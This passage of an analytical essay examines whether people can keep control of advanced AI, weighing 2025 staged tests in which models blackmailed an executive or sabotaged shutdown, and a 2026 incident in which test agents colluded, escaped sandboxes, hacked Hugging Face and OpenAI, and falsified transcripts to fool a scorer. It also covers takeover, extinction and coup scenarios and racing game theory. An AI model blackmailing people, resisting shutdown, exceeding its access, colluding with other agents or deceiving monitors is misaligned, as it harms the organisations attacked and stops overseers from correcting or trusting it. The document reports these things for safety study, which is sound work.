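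Voters are a better example of control. Most know much less about government than ministers do, yet they can vote ministers out. They don't have to understand every policy, because opposition parties, courts and journalists look for mistakes on their behalf. This supports having several AI systems check one another. But governments also depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and on workers who can strike. A superintelligence with robots would not need these people, and AI systems checking one another might have more in common with each other than with humans.

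Shareholders likewise use audits, contracts and pay that rises with the share price to control managers who know the business better than they do. They still lose money to fraud now and then, but these losses are tolerable because one dishonest manager usually can't take over the courts. Auditors are also about as intelligent as the managers they audit, so the example is much more about a gap in knowledge than a gap in ability.

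Another writer whom Yampolskiy quotes is more optimistic about controlling AI than about controlling managers, because designers can set an AI's goals and internal structure at will, while owners must hire people as they are. This would be a huge advantage, but present training methods don't let developers choose a system's aims so precisely. In an interview with Yuan (2021), Alfonseca makes the opposite comparison, asking whether a human being can be controlled in all circumstances. The answer is no, but societies cope because one uncontrollable person can do only limited damage.

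The pessimists' analogies also have problems. Rendall and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. This comparison is a good reason to doubt that elections or company law would work across such a gap. But unlike frogs, which had no part in creating humans, AI developers can design their systems, test early versions and decide when to release them, at least until the systems become too capable to stop.

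## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows about control

Developers can test their AI systems before anybody depends on them, and since 2025 they have caught several resisting people or breaking rules to finish a task. They have also found that this behaviour often disappears when they change the instructions or the training. Nearly all the early evidence came from staged tests, but in July 2026 it emerged that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into the computer systems of real organisations.

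### Staged tests in 2025

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants at fictional firms. In the best-known version, the model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent.

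Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down its computer. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. With an added instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

Critics called both tests contrived. Anthropic had put the threat and the means of blackmail side by side and left the model few other options. Palisade had asked o3 both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would keep it from finishing them. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when they made clear that the shutdown took priority. Palisade then tested 13 models in a larger study, and some interfered with the shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to.

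Anthropic has since reported that its newer models no longer blackmail anyone in this scenario. So developers can remove a failure once they know about it, unless the newer models have merely learned to recognise a well-known test. There is some reason to worry about this, because in one variant Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 7 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

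### The attack on Hugging Face

Before releasing its models, OpenAI measures how well they can hack. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switches off the filters that stop its public models from hacking. It runs each agent in a sandbox, an environment that should keep the agent away from the internet and other agents.

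OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks on 7 July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, to reconstruct what happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing. OpenAI could remove confidential details.

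On 8 July an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a message asking other agents for ideas. This started a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Three hours later 53 agents were using it, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 had joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents signed their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them, and some recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks.

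On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face and shared them on the board. By the next afternoon most of the messages were about attacking the site. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had already spent several hours on the board. OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code.

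About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has more safeguards.

### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to pass their tests, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They set out to fool the scorer, and to find out how it worked from Hugging Face's systems. In fact OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags on the first day.

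Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer or getting access to it, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping their fellow agents. AI systems sorted the agents into these categories, and the investigators had no time to check the results closely. OpenAI describes the agents more simply, as cheats looking for solutions online.

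Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then took part anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections sometimes changed what an agent did. At least one refused to join. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and dropped the idea when a different agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none that tried.

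At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands. The falsifications the investigators found were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer. Agents rarely wrote about deceiving people. The clearest cases involved Hugging Face, where one agent gave malicious code a harmless-sounding description. The investigators could not rule out better-hidden deception.

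### How people found it and stopped it

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but don't know which one. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data.

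OpenAI discovered its part in the attack because agents were also attacking OpenAI. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents had gained administrator control of a computing cluster. The agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. On 20 July the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

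OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the cluster. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances. In May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another, at first to ask for a missing file. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service that hosted the board. OpenAI wiped the service, tightened its security and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand that agents were communicating or why it mattered.

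OpenAI then searched its training records for the cause and found that training had rewarded agents for cheating by copying answers they should never have been able to reach. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed computer systems without permission increasingly often as training went on. They did not send unauthorised messages more often, but more of those messages involved sharing data that the agents were not supposed to share. This fits Christiano's account of how training on scores produces systems that seek high scores.

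The tasks also contributed. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the 898 tasks, but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board.

### Breaches at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute

Two days after OpenAI went public, Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its own hacking tests. When it found signs that Claude had reached the internet, it stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day, Anthropic writes, it had identified three organisations that its models had broken into. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incident dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

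Anthropic had given the models a fictional scenario and told them to find a flag on another machine, but the test environment was misconfigured and left a way out to the internet. A model that attacked a real organisation may have thought it was still in the exercise. These breaches are therefore weaker evidence of bad aims than the attack on Hugging Face, where many agents wrote that they were exceeding their task. They are still a failure of control, because Anthropic took about three months to notice the first.

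The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. It ran two hacking challenges 122 times in total, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Mythos 5 was also the model in the case Christiano cites, in which an agent invented a second user. The software maintainer the agent was trying to persuade rejected its malicious code. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), describes all the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

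AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. But a person in the same position would probably have known not to trick a stranger into installing malicious code, so the missing instruction excuses only some of the behaviour. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*.

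Two months later, in late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

### Evidence that people can keep control

People stopped each of these incidents or it ended on its own, and no injuries have been reported. OpenAI also gave up a research model and held back a new product. Anthropic temporarily halted some of its training, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). A company that can stop its own systems and chooses to do so has kept control in the most basic sense.

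OpenAI's public products have safeguards that the July agents lacked. After the attack, the company repeated the ExploitGym tests with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, and found that agents' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. In preliminary experiments, it also had a second model review a sample of the July transcripts, and that model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

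How much a hundredfold reduction helps depends on how many agents a company runs. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something like the message board, the chance that at least one of 30,000 agents would do so is about 95 percent. Cutting the rate a hundredfold would lower this to about 3 percent, but running three million agents would bring it back to 95 percent.

Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as "low". The company is judging its own product, and for about three months it did not know that its models had broken into other organisations, but it also knows far more about the model than outsiders do. The rating covers only that model. CBS News reports that in the same month Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, wrote that there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all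 humans" within a decade. Hubinger was thinking of systems that don't exist yet, so both judgements can be right.

An August 2026 study gave encouraging evidence for the plan to have AI align AI. In it, automated researchers, which are AI systems that do alignment research themselves, mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they were assigned. If this result holds up elsewhere, developers could use such systems to repair known faults much faster than human researchers can. But a fault that has been mitigated may still occur. The automated researchers also knew which failures to fix, and they would not have that information if a system hid its aims.

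The investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on AI to find out what other AI systems had done. Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They could not have done the work in six days without it. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but it overlooked data and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators never caught it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

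### Attempted takeover or badly run test

Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the whole course of a takeover attempt, although the agents had no ambition to take over. Ajeya Cotra reached a similar view after helping to investigate the attack. She had expected to find a few agents stealing answers, but found an organisation of more than a thousand. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier.

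Cotra means that the agents had come a long way in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and that another jump of that size could motivate them to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. She isn't giving a probability. She thinks leading agents will probably be capable of this by early 2027. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its research, while governments came to depend on its products. But nobody can measure how close an incident is to that outcome. Cotra writes that the July agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky".

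Other people mainly blame OpenAI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace* argues that the company could have run the tests on properly isolated machines at small to moderate cost, since current models can't "magically break out". Martin Alderson, discussed in Willison (2026), points out that Hugging Face is unusually easy to attack because it runs untrusted code for so many users. The Record notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, which makes it hard to believe that the incident was a publicity stunt, as some commentators suspected.

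Poor security explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them for days, but not why nearly all the agents already on the board joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds. Training explains that better, since OpenAI had rewarded persistence and, by accident, cheating. But a system that cheats because its task is impossible and it was rewarded for cheating may stop when developers change the tasks and the rewards. The table sets out what each side should expect to see.

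| What to observe | If the main causes were faulty tests and poor security | If systems are increasingly inclined to escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with solvable tasks and clear limits | They almost always stay within the limits | They still break them when this raises their score |
| Models trained without rewards for cheating | They also cheat less in unfamiliar situations | They cheat less only where they expect a check |
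| Concealment | Agents hide little, and mainly from automated scorers | Agents hide from people and from monitoring systems |
| The end of a task | Agents stop | Agents keep their access or leave it for others |
| Better isolation | Incidents become rare even as models improve | Incidents return as models improve |

The evidence is mixed. The hundredfold drop under ordinary instructions, the 93 percent figure for unsolved tasks and the rarity of attempts to deceive people all fit the left-hand column. GPT-6.1 Astra fits the right-hand column better, because OpenAI already knew about the problem and had strong reasons to fix it. The agents' behaviour at the end of tasks is ambiguous. They passed their notes on to others, and on 19 July a different model regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. The earlier agents may have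 been storing these for their own use rather than for successors.

More thorough investigations could settle some of this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to establish whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, which training runs taught them to misbehave, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and his colleagues covered none of these questions. OpenAI's own report discusses the role of training, but the investigators did not check its claims.

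### From these systems to a superintelligence

None of these systems is a superintelligence, so both sides have to extrapolate. The failures may be limited to an early and careless period, because developers can remove impossible tasks, stop rewarding cheating and isolate their tests properly. A more capable system might also need to cheat less often and might better understand what its developers would object to.

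The methods that succeeded here could also fail with future systems. Hugging Face could shut the agents out because it still controlled its own computers. The investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives because the agents wrote their reasoning in words and made little effort to disguise it. One agent even supposed its thoughts might not be logged. A system that knew people were reading its reasoning, or that no longer reasoned in words, would leave much less evidence of its motives.

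Greater ability could make failures harder to detect. The agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got their flags. If they had known that nobody would check, they could have submitted the flags on 8 July without touching Hugging Face. OpenAI would have recorded excellent scores and might never have learned that its agents had cheated.

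## How bad would lost control be, and how good would a controlled victory be?

Whether it makes sense to race to build superintelligence depends on what the winner would gain and what everyone would lose if control failed. Losing control might kill everyone, or leave people alive with no say over what happens to them. A controlled superintelligence might make everyone rich, or make one person ruler of the world.

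People in the AI industry often give their p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Some of them mean human extinction and others include lesser disasters, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In his Toronto lectures, Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if the planet became uninhabitable. He said a takeover would end human self-determination even if everyone survived. His coin-flip estimate is therefore for people losing power, and the chance of extinction is lower.

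### Would a superintelligence spare anyone?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares considers a superintelligence that doesn't care whether people live or die. Whatever its aims, it can achieve more of them with more energy. It could burn plants, animals and people as fuel, or surround the sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth to freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of people in particular, because they might build another superintelligence that could be a real rival.

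Soares concludes that a superintelligence would spare people only if it cared about them. He thinks people keep cows alive partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's atoms into anything more useful than a cow. When cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell sharply, and the horses that remain are kept because some people like them.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky rejects the common argument that a superintelligence would spare people because doing so would take almost none of its resources. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the sun's light. He compares asking for that light to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he says Arnault would refuse.

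Christiano, replying to Soares online, guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI that cared even very slightly about people surviving could therefore spare them.

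Soares and Yudkowsky answer that giving an AI the right kind of slight concern is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In the *Transcript* of a question session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky compares it to having a computer run Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, describes a hypothetical AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them.

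In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Christiano about the cost. A commenter objects that caring a little about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible could care a little about humans and still prefer one more galaxy. Greenblatt replies that concern for existing beings often works differently, since hardly anyone would kill everybody on Earth to gain a galaxy.

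This makes it hard to defend the claim that extinction is nearly certain, which requires confidence that a superintelligence would have no such scruple at all. But people might not survive even if sparing them would take few of the AI's resources. In these scenarios, the developers have failed to give the AI the aims they intended, so people's lives would depend on an aim it had picked up more or less by accident.

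### How many people might die

Greenblatt estimated how likely each possibility was, but warned that his notes were "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. In all his estimates, he assumes that misaligned AI has taken over. For the takeover itself, he also assumes that industrial expansion does not kill everyone.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
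| Industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

Greenblatt's industrial figures would be much higher if he didn't expect the AI to care a little. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that it would care at least slightly, and about a 20 percent chance that slight concern would not be enough. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 70 percent chance that the AI would care and that this would be enough. Another commenter put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would make Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths far too low.

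How many people die during the takeover depends on how strong the AI is. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity might kill most people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of keeping power. Human coups are often fairly bloodless, but their leaders usually want a population to govern, and an AI with enough robots wouldn't need people. Greenblatt replies that an AI that gained power slowly might do better by keeping human allies than by provoking everyone with a massacre.

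Christiano thought in his exchange with Soares that war between AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A system that controls everything would lose very little by pausing for a month to protect people, but a system that paused during a war could be defeated by one that didn't. People might therefore be in more danger among several competing superintelligences than under one.

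Soares doesn't rule out that humanity would get "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer", but he thinks this matters little compared with losing the rest of the universe. In the same discussion, a commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. Someone concerned with what humanity could achieve over billions of years may see permanent disempowerment as nearly as bad as extinction, but for most people alive today the difference is enormous.

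### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Whatever its reasons, an AI would need some means of reaching people everywhere on Earth. In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND published a study of how it could do so, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, summarises their results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*:

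- Nuclear war: detonating all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors. It would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and could not irradiate all usable farmland.
- Disease: a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of designed pathogens could probably kill almost everyone it reached. The AI would still have to find a way to kill communities that isolated themselves.
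- Heating the planet: carbon dioxide would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. People already make a greater mass of plastic every year.

The hypothesis therefore held up for nuclear weapons but not for the other two. Vermeer adds that an AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep working after society collapsed. He says none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

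The study examines whether AI could kill everyone but doesn't estimate how likely that is. It also leaves out the cause that Greenblatt considers most likely to end humanity, in which an AI covers the planet with industry and people die as a side effect.

In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a post on LessWrong, one writer adds that an AI that had permanently taken control would have billions of years to find the last survivors. The obstacles RAND describes are therefore much more reassuring about an AI that still has to hide its plans than about one that has already taken control.

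### Losing power without a takeover

People could also lose power without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they depend on people to run them, and that AI could gradually end this dependence.

Companies need workers, so they pay wages, and people spend those wages on what they want. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, what people want will matter less to companies, and a growing part of the economy could consist of AI-run companies trading with one another.

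Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argues that democracy spread mainly through competition, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. A government that raised its revenue from AI companies and fought with machines would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or angry.

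Culture has had a similar limit. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper, highlights the original paper's point that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. Without that limit, harmful ideas could spread much further, especially if AI systems wrote most of what other AI systems read.

These changes could reinforce one another, since people without jobs have less influence on the government, and a government that needs them less may not protect their incomes. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, imagines a future where elections continue but AI bureaucracies have become too complicated for any government to change. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks humans would be unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long, and writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution.

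People might keep their property and political rights even if the economy no longer needed their work. Retired people do little paid work, yet many of them own property, vote and live well. Everyone else might do the same if they owned shares in the automated economy. But retired people live in countries that still need workers, and shares would support people only as long as the state protected their ownership.

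People could also ask their AI systems how to keep their influence, and obedient systems would give them good advice. But people might not be able to follow that advice alone. A company that insisted on human managers could go bankrupt, and a country that insisted on human soldiers could lose a war. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international coordination and regulation as well as more research.

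*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment might instead lead to strikes, new laws or a revolt while these could still work. To succeed, gradual disempowerment would have to be slow enough to avoid a revolt but too fast for institutions to adapt.

It could be hard to say when people had lost control. Duvenaud argues, in an interview with Wiblin, that they could lose it even if every AI did exactly what people told it. Each company could still control its own system while nobody could stop or redirect all the systems together. A country could therefore win the race and avoid a takeover, but its citizens could still end up no longer deciding anything. If a few people did keep control of all the systems together, everyone else would have lost power to them rather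 than to AI.

### How a few people could take over

A coup using AI could happen quickly. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what a small group, or even one person, could do with AI that surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

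As Davidson and colleagues point out, even dictators depend on other people to stay in power. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can ignore orders, and anyone in a plot can give it away. Suppose a coup needs 200 people, each with a 2 percent chance of warning somebody. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody gives a warning is about 2 percent. If AI systems replace all but five of them, that chance rises to about 90 percent. The plotters would also need far fewer people willing to kill their fellow citizens.

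AI systems could also have secret loyalties. An engineer or company head could train a system to behave normally but serve one person when the opportunity came. The government might then install it throughout the army without knowing who could command it. Because developers cannot read a system's aims from its weights, an audit could miss such a loyalty. If the system helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

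Finally, a few officials or executives might have sole access to the most capable systems. They could use these systems to plan, persuade and develop weapons for months before anyone outside knew what the systems could do. This danger is greatest if progress is fast.

In Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson also describes coups without soldiers, in which private groups build their own AI-controlled armed forces or elected leaders use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

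All this assumes that the AI obeys the plotters. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup would make it easier for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI with weapons and computer networks, and could not easily ask other people to monitor it.

### Would the government still answer to anyone?

A government can arrest a company's executives and cut the power to its data centres. A post in Forethought's newsletter claims that the US government "threatened to destroy Anthropic" when the company insisted that its AI not be used for legal mass surveillance. If so, even a leading AI company is in a weak position against its government today.

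That could change as the government came to depend on the company's systems. Officials would need the company's engineers to tell them what a system could do and whether it was safe. If the police and the army also used the company's system, the government might not be able to use either against the company. So the government would need its own experts and a way to switch suppliers before it relied on the system for anything vital.

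Giving the government firm control creates a different problem, because companies can then no longer check a president by refusing an order. Davidson and colleagues therefore want to spread power among several groups. They recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and give several groups access to those systems. They also recommend that governments increase their oversight of the projects, set principles for their own use of AI, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

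These safeguards are harder to maintain during a race. Sharing a system with more people gives spies more chances to steal it, and independent oversight takes time. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state racing for superintelligence would have to work quickly and secretly, without input from the public. They also argue that a system powerful enough to dominate other states would give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home. In their view, an American victory would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

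Nuclear weapons are only a partial counterexample. They gave American presidents vast power abroad without making them dictators, but a president can't use them to govern Americans, whereas a superintelligence could watch people, persuade them and run the police. A democracy would have a better chance of lasting if its legislature, courts and opposition had systems as capable as the president's, though a government in a race might see that as an unacceptable security risk.

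### What the rest of the world could get

A controlled victory could still go well. A leader that nobody could defeat could stop wars between other countries and prevent anyone from building unsafe AI or biological weapons. It could also share medicines and machines while giving up little itself. Aschenbrenner hopes for something like this, with America sharing the benefits and promising not to interfere.

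The Forethought post suggests that America might come to produce 99 percent of the world's output. If the world economy also grew a hundredfold, the remaining 1 percent would equal everything the world produces today. The other countries now produce about three quarters of that, so together they would be about a third richer but have almost no economic weight.

This resembles the argument that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing humanity, but it is more convincing for a human victor because most human rulers care at least somewhat about people. Still, the billionaire in Yudkowsky's analogy is human and won't give a stranger even a tiny fraction of his wealth, and a generous victor might stop sharing after a change of government.

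The post considers how countries that build no frontier AI could avoid depending on the victor's goodwill. It focuses on "middle powers" with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of Europe. It advises them to secure access to America's frontier AI rather than build their own, because they would struggle to catch up. They can bargain for that access because America needs their chips and chipmaking equipment to compete with China.

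They could host American data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest in the AI companies, and build the factories and robots that AI would need to be useful. Most of the machinery and expertise that AI has to work with is outside America, so they might keep a good share of the gains. If America still refused them access, they could threaten to sell their chips to China. They could also demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if America broke the deal.

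These threats would be dangerous. America might treat a deal with China as a betrayal, and it would be unlikely to let allies destroy its most valuable industry at will. The middle powers' interests also differ from one another, and America could offer some of them better terms than others. Countries without chip factories, large markets or nuclear weapons would have much less to bargain with, and most of the world's people live in such countries.

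The middle powers would also lose influence as America pulled ahead. Before that happens, the post suggests, they should demand that America design its superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. America's economy could still outgrow theirs, but their citizens could be rich and free. The author lives in Britain and admits to being biased, but America might benefit too, because rivals that felt safe would have less reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

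The promise would be binding only if America could not retrain the system, switch it off, replace it with a more obedient one or destroy the computers it ran on. Inspectors would therefore have to check how the system was trained and also judge whether it could hold out against every human and AI that America might use against it. The post compares this second task to predicting the winner of a civil war.

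A superintelligence that kept this promise would be outside human control, so nobody could correct a mistake in its design. If the victor kept the ability to correct mistakes, it could also use that ability to break the promise, so other countries would still have to trust whoever was in charge.

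## Should a state race, given the risk of losing control?

A government deciding whether to race has to weigh winning safely against losing to a rival, and against a loss of control that would ruin both. Researchers can weigh these outcomes numerically using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models give different results on whether racing makes sense, mainly because they use different assumptions about what a state gets if it holds back while its rival continues.

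### Buying speed with safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early and influential model of a race to build AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of care. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance that the AI is safe equals that team's level of care.

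Suppose two teams both know that one of them is ahead by 0.3, and each thinks losing to the other would be as bad as a disaster. The team behind would take any risk for a chance of winning, so it cuts its level of care to zero. The leader can then win only by keeping its own level of care below 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster more than 70 percent. With a lead of 0.8, it could have kept that risk to little more than 20 percent.

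In this model, the danger grows if the teams are more hostile to each other or know more about each other's progress. Knowledge increases the danger because a team that knows its rival is close also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

The teams have no way to agree to stop, and a disaster is never worse for them than losing to their bitterest enemy. A government that thinks extinction is much worse than defeat might choose differently.

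### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that people give as reasons to race, and argue that if both are true, a race would be ruinous. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence.

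It could start a war, because a state that saw its rival about to gain such an advantage would have good reason to attack. They consider three ways in which the leader might avoid this:

- The rival has not realised what superintelligence could do. But then the rival isn't racing either, and the leader has no reason to race.
- The leader keeps its project secret. But the project would need enormous data centres, and rivals could monitor its energy use, its suppliers and its researchers.
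- The rival thinks it can still win. But then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the leader's work may decide to attack instead.

The race would also make it harder to keep control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead would probably be decisive only if AI improved too fast for rivals to respond. The same speed would leave developers very little time to adapt their methods of control to each new generation of AI. If they failed, they would lose control of a system that could defeat any army, including their own country's.

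People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine.

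But they chose these numbers to illustrate a trust dilemma, so the numbers aren't evidence that states are in one. Whether states are in one depends on how likely a loss of control is and how much worse it would be than defeat.

### A worked case with two states

Suppose two equally capable states can each race or pause. If one wins safely, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If either loses control, both get −C. When C is 1, the gap between defeat and loss of control is the same as the gap between victory and defeat.

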